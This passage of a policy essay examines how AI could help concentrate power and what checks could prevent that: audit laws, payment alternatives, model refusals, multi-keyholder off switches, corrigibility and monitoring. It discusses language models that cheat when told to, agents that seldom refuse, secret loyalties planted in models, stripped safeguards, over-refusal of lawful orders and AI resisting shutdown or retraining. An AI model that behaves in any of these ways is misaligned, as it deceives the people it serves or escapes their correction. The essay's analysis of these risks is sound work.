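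Opponents can block such a law before it passes or overturn it afterward. New York's legislature approved a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during later negotiations in which industry was heavily involved. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission has since proposed a statement that federal rules override some of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to override state laws.

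The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require independent audits nationally, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also bar states from adding their own audit duties. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed letting stronger state laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that nobody had yet published the full text. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules could drive smaller firms out of some states. A strong federal audit would address his concern without weakening any safeguards, but a weak one that overrode Illinois's rules would leave the public with less protection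 than it has now.

The federal government has so far relied on a promise from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

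Until then, each board enforces the accord on its own company. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, holds a majority of its shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

Another voluntary framework, linked to an executive order of 2 June, could add to the danger. It lets the government review advanced models in confidence and gives it priority access. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework. Early access helps officials prepare for new dangers, but if only a few officials have it and nobody outside knows the terms, it starts to resemble the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

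### Somewhere else to go

Emerson's reasoning implies that a controller loses power whenever its users gain an alternative, even without audits. Cash is the simplest alternative. Norwegians have had a stronger right to pay with it in staffed shops since October 2024, and Slovakia added a right to pay in cash to its constitution in 2023. Britain requires the largest banks to keep cash available locally, but shops may refuse it. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide duty to accept cash in 2023, and national governments backed a version in December 2025 that exempts online sales and unstaffed tills.

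Regulators and courts can enforce these rules against a shopkeeper, but are much less effective against a government that cancels banknotes. In November 2016, India's government withdrew about 86% of the country's cash by value with a few hours' notice.

Since 2016 everyone legally resident in the EU, including people without a fixed address, has had a right to a basic payment account. The law requires banks to refuse an account only if opening it would break the rules on money laundering and terrorist financing, so foreign sanctions alone don't oblige them to refuse. This gives the sanctioned judges in The Hague an argument for getting an account, but a bank with American business may still turn them away because it would rather risk a lawsuit than a US penalty. A government can also override such a right. Canadian law already entitled nearly everyone to open a bank account when the 2022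 emergency order froze some people's accounts.

Rules that make services work together help people who would leave a platform if their friends could still reach them. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, WhatsApp has to exchange messages with smaller apps that ask for it. Meta opened WhatsApp to the first two, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. From 1 July 2027, Utah will require social media companies to let users move their data, including their list of connections, to a rival, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither law obliges anyone to build a good rival, and a government that controls the network can block one.

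Europe is also trying to depend less on American companies. In 2025 the European Central Bank counted 13 euro-area countries without a national card network. A group of European banks launched a payment service, Wero, in 2024. It has tens of millions of users in a few countries, but it began with transfers between people and is only gradually reaching shops. The central bank hopes to issue a digital euro, an electronic form of cash, in 2029 if lawmakers approve it in time. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes away from Microsoft in October 2025. The same month, the International Criminal Court said it would adopt openDesk, a German office software package whose code anyone may inspect and run on their own computers.

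These changes would protect a judge under US sanctions, but they would do less for a protester whose own European government wanted to freeze her account. A digital euro could also become a new chokepoint if it replaced cash. To try to prevent this, the Commission has proposed banning money that works only for certain purchases and allowing offline payments with roughly the privacy of cash.

### AI that refuses

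In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which describes how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." To judge legitimacy, Claude is to consider whether the person is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or voters could still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. Anthropic's reason is that AI could replace the helpers La Boétie's tyrant relied on.

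OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is broader and less direct. In it, OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI also instructs its models not to enforce the law on their own initiative, for example by whistleblowing. Davidson and colleagues, however, want an AI system to alert independent people if someone asks it to help with a coup.

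A written rule doesn't show how a model behaves. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) had people and language models report die rolls on behalf of somebody who earned more for higher numbers. When that person told them outright to cheat, the models complied much more often than the people did. Instructions that explicitly banned cheating reduced it more than general appeals to honesty did. The sums were tiny and newer models may do better, but the experiment tests what La Boétie's argument depends on, which is whether the helper refuses. In the more recent attack on Hugging Face, few of the agents refused.

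Few public tests seem to measure whether a model would help someone seize a government. A useful test would spread the plan over weeks of plausible requests. It would also have to include many requests for help with lawful lobbying and campaigning. Otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything political, which would make it useless for legitimate political work.

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, whoever gives the order. It calls agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". An employer who tells an accountant to commit fraud has to worry that she will refuse or later testify, but an AI henchman would do neither. Punishing whoever gave the order works for fraud, but not for a successful coup, because the culprit then runs the courts. The paper therefore proposes placing legal duties on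 the agents themselves, without treating them as persons, and applying the strictest rules to agents that exercise government power.

People who seize power often change the law first. On 23 March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The police had already arrested many Communist deputies, and stormtroopers stood in the building. An AI system that followed any law published in the official gazette would have served the new regime from the next day.

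Developers could have their systems follow the law as it stood on a fixed date, but then the systems would not follow any later reforms by parliament. They could instead have the AI examine how a law was passed. It would then have to decide whether arrests and the presence of stormtroopers make a vote invalid, and in a less obvious case a president and a court might give it opposite answers. Anthropic lets Claude value checks and balances even where the law doesn't require them, but this leaves a private company to describe what legitimacy means. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal. Davidson and colleagues give the example of planting a secret loyalty in an AI system, which they would forbid separately.

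The developer enforces these refusals, but it can also train them away. Companies often keep versions of their models without safeguards for research. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies avoid making such versions where possible, and otherwise monitor their use and require several colleagues to approve it. A ruler could also bypass the company by downloading a publicly available model and removing its refusals himself, though for now that model would usually be weaker.

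### A switch with five keyholders

Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to who holds it. A safeguard can therefore return control to one group by taking it from another, and an off switch is the clearest example.

Someone must be able to stop a payment system that is sending wages to the wrong accounts. But that person could also stop it in the week before an election, and the Starshield cuts in Ukraine showed how hard it can be to find out who gave the order. Suppose each person who might be given this power has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse it and, independently, a 10% chance of being out of reach in an emergency.

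| Who must agree to switch off | Chance that misuse is possible | Chance that nobody can stop a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The three-of-five rule does better than a single keyholder on both counts. But the figures depend on the five being independent. If one president can appoint and dismiss them all, the risk of misuse returns to roughly that of a single keyholder. The internet's naming system already uses a similar rule, under which at least three of seven trusted people from different countries have to attend before anyone can use its master key.

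Gathering three keyholders would take too long in a failure as fast as Knight Capital's. One keyholder could therefore have the power to pause the system for an hour, after which service would resume automatically unless three agreed to extend the pause. It also helps if the switch can stop only a whole function, such as all transfers, because a ruler then couldn't use it against one customer without hurting his own supporters too. Banks do need to freeze individual accounts, but a court can hold that power instead of the keyholders.

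### Obedient or stubborn?

Developers want AI systems to accept correction because today's training methods leave errors that nobody notices until later. A system that resisted whenever it disagreed with its developers would be hard to repair, and it might be most confident about its worst errors. But if all these systems obeyed perfectly, they would serve anyone who gained control of them.

A military AI system designed to refuse unlawful orders may also refuse lawful ones. If it received 10,000 orders, one of them unlawful, and was wrong about 1% of the rest, it would refuse about 100 lawful orders for the one unlawful order. Officers would soon demand an override, which a plotter could also use. Sending doubtful orders to a second officer or a military judge would be more workable, as long as neither answered to the person who gave the order.

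Under one design, the system always obeys an order to stop but may refuse an order to act. Anthropic asks for roughly this from Claude, which may object openly and refuse to take part but shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or try to escape being shut down or retrained. This keeps most of the benefit of obedience, since an AI that stops when told to can do little further harm.

A leader whose AI refuses to take part in a coup can shut it down and train a replacement that doesn't refuse, so retraining also needs several people's approval. Even then, refusal may not be enough, because, as Davidson warned, a coup can succeed if the machines do nothing to stop it.

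### One provider or many?

Davidson and colleagues lean against having one organisation develop all the most advanced AI, because no outsider would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and the army and government would both depend on that organisation. They also take the advantages of a single project seriously. It could take its time over safety instead of racing competitors, and foreign spies would have only one target, which it could guard heavily.

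The two sides worry about different failures, theft of a model and capture of a government's AI. A thief who wants to copy an advanced model needs to breach only one provider, while someone who wants to command most of a government's AI has to capture most of its providers. Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance of being breached or captured, and one heavily guarded project has a 2% chance. With five companies, the risk of at least one theft is about 23%, but the risk of losing at least three companies is only about 0.1%. With the single project, both risks are 2%. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether theft or capture would do more damage, which these invented percentages don't measure.

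Common security rules would lower the first figure without merging the companies. Armies could also have one company's AI check another's. But having five providers adds little protection if they share a weakness. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airlines and hospitals at the same time because they all ran its software. Davidson and colleagues note that competing developers' systems could all have the same secret loyalty if they were built with one company's AI.

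If a government created a single project, it could let several private companies sell access to the project's models, give courts and legislative committees oversight, and perhaps require the legislature to approve senior appointments. A president with a loyal majority in the legislature could still evade its checks, and eventually those of the courts.

### Watching machines without watching people

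OpenAI took about eight weeks to act on its agents' behaviour, and closer monitoring would probably have shortened that. Banks often can't tell an agent's transfer from a customer's, so a family may be unable to prove whether the customer or the agent sent the money. More logging would help in both cases.

The same logs record which clinic the mother pays and whom the daughter visits. A review meant to catch a plot against the government will also pick up opponents planning a lawful protest, since both involve contact lists, messages and money. A company also cannot be sure it will control how its logs are used. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep even conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case.

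Some designs reduce what the watchers see. Alex Tamkin and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic built Clio, in which an AI system groups large numbers of conversations by topic and shows analysts a summary of each group. This helps analysts notice when a new kind of misuse is spreading, but it is poor at finding one careful plotter, whose conversations would be summarized along with many others. Companies could also encrypt detailed logs so that opening them required both an outside auditor and a judge, and delete the logs after a fixed time. That would slow investigations, and a government could pass a law demanding the keys.

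Faults are easier than plots to detect without knowing who is involved. A bank needs only the amounts and times of payments to notice that an agent is sending 200 identical ones a minute. It can then stop the agent and keep the customer's identity locked until somebody has to return the money.
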